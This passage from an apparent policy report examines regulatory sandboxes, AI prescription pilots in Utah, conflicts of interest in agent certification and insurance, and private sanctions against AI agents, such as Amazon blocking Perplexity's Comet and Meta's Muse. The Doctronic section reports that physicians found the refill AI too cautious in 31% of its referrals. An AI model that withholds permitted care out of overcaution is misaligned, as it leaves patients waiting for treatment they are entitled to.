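Few countries would have been ready. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites a count by the European Parliament's research service, which found that only Spain had a sandbox in operation in August 2025. Five countries were setting one up, four had announced that they intended to, and sixteen had communicated no plans. Spain's sandbox has taken in 12 high-risk systems. The count is more than a year old, and some of the five countries may have opened their sandboxes since.

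The European Commission was also late. It must adopt detailed rules on how the sandboxes work, and it published a draft in December 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Shaping Tomorrow reported in July 2026 that the Commission had still not adopted the rules. The Commission also proposed an EU-level sandbox, which its AI Office would run from 2028, according to CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

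Under Article 57, if a company keeps to the agreed sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for infringing the AI Act. It remains liable for any damage it causes to other people. When it leaves the sandbox, it gets a report it can use to help show that its system complies.

But most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin only when a company puts the system on the market or into service. The Act largely exempts earlier research, testing and development. A company that tests a recruitment agent on a closed server for six months would therefore gain nothing from the sandbox's relief from fines, because it could not have been fined for that testing. The relief ends when the company leaves the sandbox to sell the agent, which is when the duties begin.

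This objection is strong for closed tests but weaker for tests on real people, because the Act's exemption for development does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Protection from fines is therefore worth more in those tests. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*, new provisions on such testing began to apply on 2 August 2026. Data protection law also applies as soon as a developer uses any personal data, and this protection can cover fines under that law if the data protection authority helped supervise the trial and gave guidance.

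For many companies, the guidance is probably more useful than the relief. Working for a few months with the people who will enforce the Act could keep the developer of a high-risk agent from building something that doesn't comply. A company with a kettle-buying assistant, which isn't high-risk, has much less reason to apply.

### An AI that prescribes acne cream

In Utah's sandbox, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company to adjust how a state rule applies to one product for a limited time, if the agency in charge of the rule also signs. The first clinical agreement was with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company (Mello, 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*), a promise no private body could have made.

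A one-year pilot with another company, Nolla Health, began on 5 October 2026. Nolla's AI issues first prescriptions, a bigger step than renewing a doctor's. An adult with mild or moderate acne fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the system chooses from a list of approved creams and gels. It can't prescribe oral drugs, and it must block or refer anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding or has severe acne.

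Utah can relax only its own rules, so the state's agreement can't settle whether Nolla meets federal requirements. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), asks whether the system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration before the pilot started.

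The pilot releases the system in stages. This table follows Nolla's own description, which Lund (2026) quotes at length in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
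| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | None given |

ASCO AI in Oncology instead describes daily reviews in stage 2 and a weekly sample in stage 3. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* matches Nolla's account on both points, so the table is more likely to be right. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between its AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The state also requires that the system has missed no "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that should always block a prescription.

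Stage 1 is good at catching gross errors before they reach anyone. If the AI regularly mistook another rash for acne, two physicians looking at 100 faces would very likely notice. But with so few patients, the 95% threshold is an imprecise test. Assuming one prescription each, an AI that physicians would agree with 90% of the time in the long run has about a 6% chance of passing. One with a true rate of 96%, roughly what Nolla reports from earlier cases, has about a 21% chance of failing. The state's description asks for the 95% rate over "hundreds of cases", which would be a better test, but it's unclear how the first 100 patients would supply that many unless follow-up visits count too.

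An absence of adverse events in stage 1 is evidence about the AI and two physicians together, because a physician who stops a bad prescription prevents the harm. The number of prescriptions they stopped would be better evidence about the AI alone. Stage 1 can also end after four weeks, while acne creams often take two or three months to work, so it can show that the prescriptions looked sensible but provides little evidence of whether they helped.

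In stage 2, the AI acts before anyone checks, so this is the first real test of whether the hard stops work without a physician. Because physicians still review every case, they should spot any common mistake within about a week. By then the patient may have been using the wrong cream for days, which is tolerable for most acne creams but would not be for many other drugs. Rare harms will mostly go undetected. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has only about a 39% chance of appearing among 500 patients. Reviewers can also miss what the AI missed, such as a pregnancy the patient didn't mention, because they work from the same photographs and answers.

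Stage 3 can detect a general decline. Suppose Nolla issues 2,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review 200 of them. If the share they disagree with rises from 4% to 10%, they should find about 20 doubtful cases instead of 8, which should prompt an investigation. The sample is much worse at finding rare, serious mistakes. If two of the 2,000 prescriptions are dangerous, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 19%. Over six months at that rate, it rises to about 72%. The pilot therefore relies heavily on patients to report side effects, but some will stop using the cream and delete the app without reporting anything.

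The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that under staged designs like Utah's, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That fairly describes stage 3. Utah addresses this by requiring Nolla to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to approving every prescription. The state office also says it is less willing to test uses where a wrong answer would be more harmful or harder to undo. By that principle, the stages seem reasonable for acne creams but would provide far too little human review for a drug that can kill with one wrong dose.

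### Lessons from the refill pilot

Doctronic's pilot, which started earlier, would pass or fail the 95% mark depending on how physician approval is counted. In its first five months, its AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review.

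The AI referred the other 28% of cases to physicians, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them. Doctronic's co-chief executive said the company could tune the system to approve more. That may well help patients waiting for their tablets, but the evidence from the first five months would apply only partly to the retuned system.

Utah also changed the trial. Doctronic could at first move to the next phase after 250 renewals in total. Now each group of medications needs its own 250, so easy renewals for one kind of drug no longer count toward the next phase for harder ones. The state also removed two drugs from the list. These changes are among the most useful results of the pilot so far, and it took real use to expose the faults in the agreement's first version.

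It also needed critics. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. The state kept the pilot going. Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied that the state had no interest in any company's profits and that the agreements exist to find out whether a company can use AI safely enough to deserve temporary relief. But the state set up a working group with the board, and board members helped to develop the Nolla pilot, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

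### Who takes part, and what they claim afterwards

Sandboxes attract companies that expect to do well, and the authorities then turn many of them away. The FCA received 69 applications for its first round and accepted 24, of which 18 reached testing. About nine in ten of the firms that completed testing went on towards a wider launch. Their success is weak evidence about how the 45 rejected applicants would have done, and weaker still about firms that never applied. If Utah changes its rules for every company because Nolla did well, it will be relying on the record of a company that went through several layers of review before it treated anyone.

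The patients are a selected group as well. Nolla's are adults with mild or moderate acne who own a suitable phone, pay $4.99 a month and are willing to have an AI examine their face. The company's medical adviser told KSL that he would eventually like to include patients as young as 13, and that he sees promise in areas such as urinary infections and influenza. Good results with acne would be a reason to try a new pilot in those areas, but not to start it at stage 3 instead of stage 1.

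Neither pilot is well suited to showing whether patients are better off. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit, because most measures of benefit were due in later phases. Nolla's stages compare the AI with physicians' opinions, but high agreement doesn't show that skin clears up faster than it would with a dermatologist's care or a cream from a pharmacy. Utah could test for benefit by offering the app to a random selection of people on a waiting list and following both them and the rest of the list for a few months.

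Taking part in a sandbox can be mistaken for official approval. Utah's office states that participation is "not an endorsement or approval from the state", but ASCO AI in Oncology, a publication for cancer doctors, opened its report by saying that Nolla had "received regulatory approval". Patients looking at an app store are at least as likely to confuse the two. The EU's rules invite the same confusion, because authorities are supposed to take a company's exit report into account when they assess its system. This is sensible if the report is specific, but a company could present a favourable report as covering all its products, as it could with a certificate.

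Publishing more would help. Utah already puts its signed agreements online, including the drugs, the limits and the figures each company must report. At the end of every pilot, it could add a short statement of the evaluation boundary, the number of patients, the reviewers' findings and the stage the company reached. It should do the same for companies that drop out, because listing only those that finish makes any sandbox look successful.

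## Can assessors be independent of those who pay them?

In most of the checks described so far, the company being assessed pays the assessor. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed its AI's prescriptions, and the vendor of the kettle shop's refund agent pays for its own certificate. Even a scrupulous assessor in that position risks losing a customer whenever it reports a fault.

### Where AIUC's interests conflict

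AIUC has more roles than most assessors. It writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the audit firms, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Schellman (2026) and Sensiba have announced their accreditation (Sensiba's is provisional), so vendors already have some choice of audit firm.

According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this combination creates conflicts of interest at every step. A company that earns money from certificates has a reason to write requirements its customers can meet, to accredit firms that bring in customers and to be lenient about doubtful test results. Audit firms have a similar conflict because they compete for repeat business, and Zeltser warns that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the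 credibility of SOC reports.

AIUC's founders described their business in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host is an investor in the company. Rune Kvist said that companies that build agents pay a yearly fee, and agreed that prices range from five to six figures. Rajiv Dattani said that AIUC worked closely with its smallest customer, a company of two or three people, to install the required safeguards and fix the faults its tests had found. A company that small may need the help, but AIUC then has to judge repairs it helped make. Schellman says that it acts only as an assessor and never as an adviser, which avoids this conflict, but it still depends on vendors to choose it.

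### Does the insurance keep AIUC strict?

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that the rating agency Moody's had no direct financial stake in the accuracy of its ratings, whereas AIUC has "skin in the game". The founders model AIUC on Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers funded to test electrical products when faulty wiring was burning down houses. The insurers paid for the fire damage, so they wanted tests that caught dangerous products.

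AIUC has less at stake than a fire insurer. The founders planned to make it a managing general agent, a firm that arranges and prices policies while partner insurers pay the claims. Dattani said the insurers would pay AIUC according to their profit on the policies, so large losses would reduce or eliminate its income. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, names Beazley as one of the partners. It describes AIUC's income from the policies as commission, some of which may depend on losses staying low.

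Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC charges a vendor $50,000 a year and certifies an agent that it should have failed. The agent's weakness adds a 2% chance each year of a $5 million claim, an expected annual cost of $100,000. If AIUC receives 20% of the insurers' profit, its share of that cost is $20,000, so it still gains $30,000 a year by certifying the agent.

A hundred such decisions would probably ruin AIUC. Its insurers could expect two extra $5 million claims a year, and Kvist said that insurers facing large losses would stop working with the company. According to Fortune, he predicts that insurance for agents will be a $500 billion market by 2030. A company with that ambition would be foolish to lose its insurers' trust for certification fees. The founders' reply is therefore a fairly convincing argument that AIUC would not be lenient habitually, but a weaker one that it would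 not be lenient in a single doubtful case.

It also applies only to agents whose vendors buy the insurance. Mindgard points out that the certificate and the policy are separate products. If the refund agent's vendor buys only the certificate, AIUC earns a fee and no insurer loses money when the agent fails.

Even for insured agents, the certificate and the price of cover depend on the same evidence. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that AIUC ties the cost and availability of insurance to audit results. Insurers have few records of past losses from AI agents, so Dattani proposes using adversarial test results instead. If the tests miss a weakness, the certificate will overstate the agent's safety and the premium will be too low, and insurers may not find out until they receive claims.

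The size of the cover matters too. AIUC says its policies cover up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. A rival product has AI liability limits of $25 million or more per organisation, as Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* reports. Either would be ample for a refund agent that can pay out $1,000 a day, but Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, summarises AIUC's premise as being that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. A $50 million policy would cover a quarter of that, and the insurer would have no financial reason to worry about the rest.

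Other harms never become claims. If the refund agent wrongly turns away one customer in ten, each of them loses about $40 and hardly anyone sues, so the insurer pays nothing and the shop saves money. A leak of addresses might come to light years later, after AIUC has collected its commission. When someone does claim, AIUC predicts in its own research that there will be disputes over which policy should pay, because the business can blame the developer and the developer can reply that the business set up the agent badly, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

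General business insurance is becoming less likely to fill these gaps. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability cover, according to the law firm Fenwick. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The exclusions should send customers to AIUC, but they also leave more harms uninsured, and the founders' reply does not apply to those harms.

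One response is to make insurance compulsory. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that frontier developers should have to carry liability insurance, which would put insurers' own capital behind their risk assessments. A similar duty for agent vendors would deal with agents that are certified but uninsured, though not with harms that nobody claims for. The legal scholar Afroze looks to the mutual insurance clubs that shipowners have run since 1855, whose members cover one another's liabilities. Vendors in such a club would pay for each other's failures, so each would have a reason to want the others assessed strictly.

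### Credit ratings before 2008

Zeltser considers credit ratings the closest precedent. Before the financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that couldn't get the top AAA rating from one agency could try another. Investors relied on these ratings. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

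Those downgrades don't prove that the agencies sold their ratings. Their models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and many people who weren't paid for ratings made the same mistake. But an agency that corrected its model would have given fewer AAA ratings and lost business to one that didn't, so the payments made an honest error harder to correct.

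In agent certification, too, the seller pays for a label and the buyer relies on it without seeing the analysis. One difference is that a vendor can choose its audit firm but not the issuer of its AIUC-1 certificate, at least until a rival standard appears. Another is that American financial rules used credit ratings, for example to set how much capital a bank had to hold, so investors needed the ratings even if they doubted them. AIUC-1 is voluntary, so a shop that distrusts it can ignore it.

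Kvist is right that Moody's didn't have to pay investors whenever a AAA security failed. Penalties came much later, when Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's $864 million in 2017 to settle government claims about their ratings.

But the crisis also counts against the founders' argument, because some companies with their own money at stake made the same mistake. The insurance group AIG sold protection on highly rated mortgage securities and would lose money if they failed. It still underestimated the risk, and the US government had to commit about $180 billion to its rescue. A financial stake gives a company a reason to assess risk accurately, but doesn't make it able to. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns of a similar danger with agents. Many of them run on models from a few providers, so one flaw could cause losses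 under many policies at once.

### The certifier of the PIP implants

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, whereas product certifiers usually check whether a manufacturer follows the rules. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company that PIP paid, had certified PIP's quality system under European law.

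Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's implant factory eight times and announced every visit. It didn't test the implants or look at the company's business records, which might have shown what silicone PIP was buying. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

Women with the implants sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, in Germany and France, with different results. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though it had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, but in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

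An AIUC-1 auditor is in a similar position when it reviews a vendor's policies and logs, since the vendor pays for the audit and supplies much of the evidence. A dishonest vendor could submit a careful version of its refund agent and sell the shop a cheaper one. But AIUC also tests the agent itself every three months, whereas TÜV Rheinland didn't test the implants. Those tests would expose many faults that a document review would miss, provided the agent tested is the one on sale.

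The EU changed its rules after the scandal, and certifiers of medical devices must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. Surprise checks would be much easier to carry out on agents. A tester could buy a kettle under an ordinary name, claim that it arrived broken and compare the agent's behaviour with its results in the official assessment. The shop would have to agree to such checks in advance, but neither the shop nor the vendor would need to know the date.

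Courts can hold a certifier liable to people who never hired it, while neither the vendor's fee nor AIUC's commission makes it accountable to them. But liability works slowly. The Paris ruling came eleven years after the inspectors found the silicone, and a refund agent might go through dozens of versions in that time.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" privileges inside their companies, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

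The privileges are meant to let evaluators examine models before release. Anthropic has also partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. But Kalkar and colleagues call Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" vague. They also cite reports that developers have limited what evaluators could see and demanded results at very short notice, which makes it hard to reach a confident conclusion.

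Employee-like access is still a real concession, because it lets outsiders find things that a company would never think to disclose. But publication has already caused tension, which Kalkar and colleagues see as a threat to the evaluators' independence. A company may have good reason to redact a report that reveals trade secrets or could help an attacker. Readers can't tell whether a passage was removed for those reasons or to spare the company embarrassment, but a neutral third party could check.

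Kalkar and colleagues point out that the developer controls the terms of evaluators' access, however much it grants and whether it pays them or only invites them in. They also cite work on the social ties between evaluators and laboratory staff, who often share friends, colleagues and opinions about which risks matter. So an evaluator that takes no money from a company can still be reluctant to upset it.

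The arrangements also concern developers and their models more than deployed agents. A report on how Anthropic tests Claude could help a vendor decide whether to build on the model, but the kettle shop couldn't learn from the report whether an agent built on Claude pays refunds to people who never bought anything.

### Separating the jobs

Kalkar and colleagues want to divide the work so that no institution both makes the rules and checks how it applies them. Their proposals are for independent verification organisations, but most would also suit agent certification.

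| Job | Under AIUC-1 | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Write the requirements | AIUC, with outside contributors | A standards body |
| Approve the assessors | AIUC | An oversight body that does no assessments |
| Choose the assessor | The vendor picks the audit firm; AIUC runs the tests | A fund administrator |
| Pay the assessor | The vendor | A pooled fund that companies must pay into |
| Decide what the findings mean | AIUC, when it issues the certificate | Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers |

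The second row, which separates accreditation from assessment, would be the easiest for AIUC to adopt. An outside accreditor could approve the audit firms and check AIUC's own testing, as national accreditation bodies already do for companies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. The proposal would also stop assessors from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess, so AIUC's smallest customers would have to get that help elsewhere.

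Under the proposal, the company and the oversight body would receive the full report, and the public would get a short statement of what the evaluation covered, the overall result and its limitations. The company could respond and fix faults, but it couldn't suppress or alter an unfavourable finding, and unresolved problems would stay on the record. If the company withheld information, the assessor could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without that option, a company might get a better result by hiding its logs than by handing them over.

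In a voluntary scheme, though, a vendor that expects a bad result can avoid publication by never applying. Strict publication rules might even drive away the weaker vendors, which need assessment most. AIUC could partly solve this by listing every vendor that starts the process. A buyer could then ask a vendor why it never finished.

### How a pooled fund changes the incentives

The most ambitious proposal would require companies to pay into a fund, whose administrator would choose a qualified assessor for each job under published rules. A company could object to an assessor that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would pay the assessor for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the findings.

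Suppose an audit firm finds a serious defect in the refund agent. The firm makes $10,000 a year in profit from this vendor and hopes to keep the contract for four more years. If it reports the defect, there is a 50% chance that the vendor will move to another firm, so reporting it has an expected cost of $20,000. If it hides the defect, there is a 5% chance that a later review will find it and cost the firm $100,000 in penalties and lost work, so hiding it has an expected cost of $5,000. The firm can therefore expect to be $15,000 better off if it hides the defect.

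With a pooled fund, the vendor can't take its business elsewhere. Reporting the defect costs the firm nothing, while hiding it still has an expected cost of $5,000. The firm is now better off reporting the defect, even though it is no more honest than before and the chance of a review is the same.

But the fund doesn't make the firm test thoroughly. If thorough tests cost $8,000 more than superficial ones, the firm saves money by running the superficial ones, because its expected penalty is still only $5,000. To change that, the administrator would have to review more than 8% of assessments, assuming a review always exposes careless work. Kalkar and colleagues therefore combine the fund with quality reviews, some of randomly chosen assessments and some prompted by complaints. The results would influence who gets the next assignment.

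Reviews could do much of this without a fund. In the example, reviewing just over 20% of assessments would make it cheaper to report the defect, even if the vendor chose its auditor. The case for a fund is stronger when leniency is hard to prove. A reviewer can easily show that an auditor skipped a test, but may struggle to show that it should have rated a defect serious rather than minor.

Good experimental evidence supports the combination. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied auditors who measured factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less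 likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Pollution is also easier to recheck than an agent's judgement, so the effect on agent audits might be smaller.

A fund costs more than the assessments alone. If 200 vendors each need a $40,000 assessment, the assessments total $8 million. Reviewing 10% of the assessments at $20,000 each adds $400,000. If administration and a reserve for repeat tests add $1.2 million, the total is $9.6 million, or $48,000 per vendor, an increase of 20%. The proposal includes a sliding scale, which would lower the fees for small vendors and raise them for large ones. Vendors might also wait longer for an assessor, a new assessor would need time to learn an unfamiliar product, and companies might lobby the administrator instead of the auditors.

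Somebody also has to make companies pay. Kalkar and colleagues cite Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms and gets its money from an irrevocable trust that started with $130 million. The trust gives the board some distance from Meta, but the board still relies on the company to top up the trust. They therefore prefer compulsory fees, such as those that American companies pay towards the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. That precedent supports only part of the plan, because those fees fund the supervision of auditors, whom companies still choose and pay themselves.

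In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to new mortgage securities and similar products. The final law instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea. The commission published its study in 2012 but didn't set up an assignment system, and issuers went on choosing and paying their own agencies.

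## What makes a private rule bind?

If a strict assessor finds that the refund agent pays people who never bought a kettle, nothing changes until someone with power over the vendor acts on the finding. Under private rules, that someone is usually another business that can withhold something the vendor needs.

### Six sanctions

The sanctions below run roughly from weakest to strongest. The order varies with the business. For example, a vendor that sells only to small shops might be little affected by losing its insurance.

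| Sanction | Who imposes it | How fast it works | Whom it reaches | Where to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a certificate | The issuer, such as AIUC | After the next failed test or audit | Vendors whose customers ask for the certificate | The issuer, then the courts |
| Removal from a register | A card network or other directory owner | When checkers refresh their stored keys | The developer, at every site that uses the register | The directory owner, then the courts |
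| Refusal of access | A website, or the firm that filters its traffic | At once | The developer and its users, on that site | Usually only the site itself |
| Contract penalties | A platform or customer | Suspension at once, damages after months or years | Those who accepted the contract | Courts or arbitration |
| Loss of insurance | The insurer | At renewal, or when it rejects a claim | Vendors whose customers or lenders demand cover | Courts, or a complaint to the insurance regulator |
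| Loss of the power to pay | A card network or bank | At once | The whole business | The bank or network, then the courts |

Removal from a card network's directory could become a much stronger sanction than it is now. Under Cloudflare's planned rule, one decision by Visa would change how every site that adopts the rule treats an agent. But the agent would lose only its easy way past the bot defences, and a site could still let it in.

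Contract penalties mostly fall on the business rather than the platform. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes platform contracts as private regulation, because the platform alone writes and can change them, and can usually suspend a business immediately. The business must also often compensate the platform for claims that arise from the business's use of the service. A shop could therefore owe money for harm caused by an agent that it neither built nor controlled. Platforms would answer that they are using ordinary freedom of contract. A shop with good alternatives can indeed leave, but many small sellers on Amazon can't.

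European sellers have somewhat better protection. Under the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation, a platform must give 30 days' notice and reasons before it ends a seller's account, and must run a complaints procedure. FBT Gibbons finds nothing comparable in the United States. The regulation protects businesses that sell through a platform, so it would probably not help the developer of a shopper's agent. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation.

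A private rule binds most strongly when a business that breaks it can lose the ability to take payments. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments on Pornhub after *The New York Times* reported that the site hosted videos of child abuse. Four days later, Pornhub removed millions of videos that unverified users had uploaded. A bank that drops a merchant for serious breaches also adds it to a Mastercard-run list that other banks check before accepting a new merchant. The entry stays for five years, and in practice only the bank that made it can get it removed.

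### Agents that Amazon has blocked

Few cases of agents losing access are public, and the two best documented involve Amazon. There seem to be no public reports of Visa or Mastercard removing an agent from their directories, or of AIUC withdrawing a certificate. These schemes are new, and their owners have little reason to publicize failures.

Amazon first tried to block Perplexity's Comet browser by recognising its digital fingerprint, the combination of technical details that distinguishes one browser from another. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Perplexity then released an update that evaded the block. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter and later sued.

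On 20 September 2026, Amazon began to block Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched earlier that month. In a popup, Amazon told users who sent Muse to shop there that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking terms they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had already refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse couldn't see users' passwords or payment methods.

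The shoppers had no say in either decision, though they could still buy from Amazon themselves or send Muse to another shop. Meta doesn't seem to have suffered much at first. Its shares rose more than 11% the day after the block began. In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*, Deutscher (2026) takes this as a sign that investors didn't expect the ban to hurt Muse. But shares in several chipmakers also rose sharply, so investors may simply have been excited about agents. Smaller developers would probably find it much harder to attract users to a shopping agent that can't use Amazon.

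### How Symantec lost the browsers' trust

Web certificates are the closest precedent for a binding private rule. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority, which confirms that the site's public key belongs to that web address. Browser makers decide which authorities to trust. If they stop trusting one, visitors to its customers' sites see a full-page security warning.

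Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities. On 14 September 2015, its Thawte brand created a certificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. Google found it in the Certificate Transparency logs, public records of certificates that anyone can search. Symantec said its staff had been running tests and reported 23 improper certificates. Google's engineers quickly found more, and Symantec then counted another 164, plus 2,458 for web addresses that nobody had registered. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

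In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who ran a small certificate business, searched the logs and found another batch of improper certificates. Symantec identified 127. On 23 March, Google's Chrome team announced that the investigation had grown to cover at least 30,000 certificates, issued over several years. Symantec called this figure exaggerated and misleading, and maintained that the correct number was 127.

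That July, Google settled on a plan for Chrome to stop trusting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October. In August 2017, Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in the company. Chrome kept to its dates, but Mozilla postponed the final step of its own plan for Firefox because more than 1% of the million most popular sites still used the affected certificates.

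The sanction worked because a handful of companies make nearly all the browsers that people use, and their software checks certificates automatically. No visitor had to read about Symantec or decide whether to trust it. Symantec also couldn't hide the breach, since each improper certificate was a signed public record of its own mistake. Finally, Google gave site owners more than a year to switch to another authority. (Google had set up its own certificate authority in January 2017, so it was also judging a competitor, but the public logs let others check its evidence.)

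Private rules for agents meet these conditions only in part. Payments come closest to having few gatekeepers, because Visa and Mastercard handle so many online purchases. Outside payments, thousands of websites each decide for themselves, although Cloudflare and a few large merchants have unusual influence.

Cloudflare can automatically verify an agent's identity by checking its signature. But a shop normally serves visitors without a signature, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. By contrast, a browser warns its user when a website has no valid certificate. Suitability checks are further behind, because no checkout software looks for an AIUC-1 certificate. A shop has to ask for the certificate, read it and decide what it means.

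Breaches by agents are also much harder to see. If the refund agent pays a false claim, the evidence is in the shop's private records, and the vendor's other customers may never hear of it. A public register of serious failures would help if it listed the product, version and outcome. Vendors would resist it, and shops might not want to publicise their losses. Insurers would benefit from the data, so they could make such reports a condition of cover.

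### May a site refuse an agent that its own user sent?

Private rule-makers turn to the courts when their own sanctions fail, as Amazon did after Perplexity got round its block. The district court's injunction of 9 March 2026 would have banned Perplexity's Comet assistant from Amazon, but the appeals court paused it about a week later, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The appeals court vacated the injunction in August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) identifies that decision as the first ruling by a federal appeals court on how the anti-hacking law applies to agents.

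The ruling depended heavily on where the software runs. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Comet runs on the shopper's computer. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions about where to click. The shopper's browser then contacts Amazon. The judges held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not, by itself, amount to entering Amazon's computers.

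Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the same court had found a social media aggregator liable under the anti-hacking law even though its users had given permission. The judges found the facts too different. McCarthy adds that they worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent. They concluded that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

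Meta might not be able to rely on this reasoning. According to Deutscher, each copy of Muse runs in a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, within Meta's infrastructure. If that machine contacts Amazon directly, Meta looks more like the aggregator. A court could still decide that the user, not Meta, accesses Amazon, because the user gives Muse its task. But a developer would be unwise to assume that the Comet ruling covers every shopping agent.

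The facts about Comet are also in dispute. On 21 September 2026, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and, according to Constantin, accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns how Perplexity's servers interact with Amazon's, it could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling. The district court must now consider the amended complaint.

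Contract claims are also difficult. Amazon's terms bind the shopper most directly, but Amazon would gain little by suing a shopper over a single purchase, and closing the account is quicker and cheaper. Against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that the company accepted the terms itself or wrongly induced customers to break them. Amazon would also have to show its losses, which might include advertising income. Claiming that income would support Perplexity's argument, reported by RetailWire, that Amazon's real aim is to protect its advertising.

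Eric Goldman, a law professor who published McCarthy's analysis with his own comments, worries that if every site can ban agents in its terms, people may have to check each site's rules before sending an agent there. They could also break a contract without knowing it. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and a site owner needs some way to keep out hostile software.

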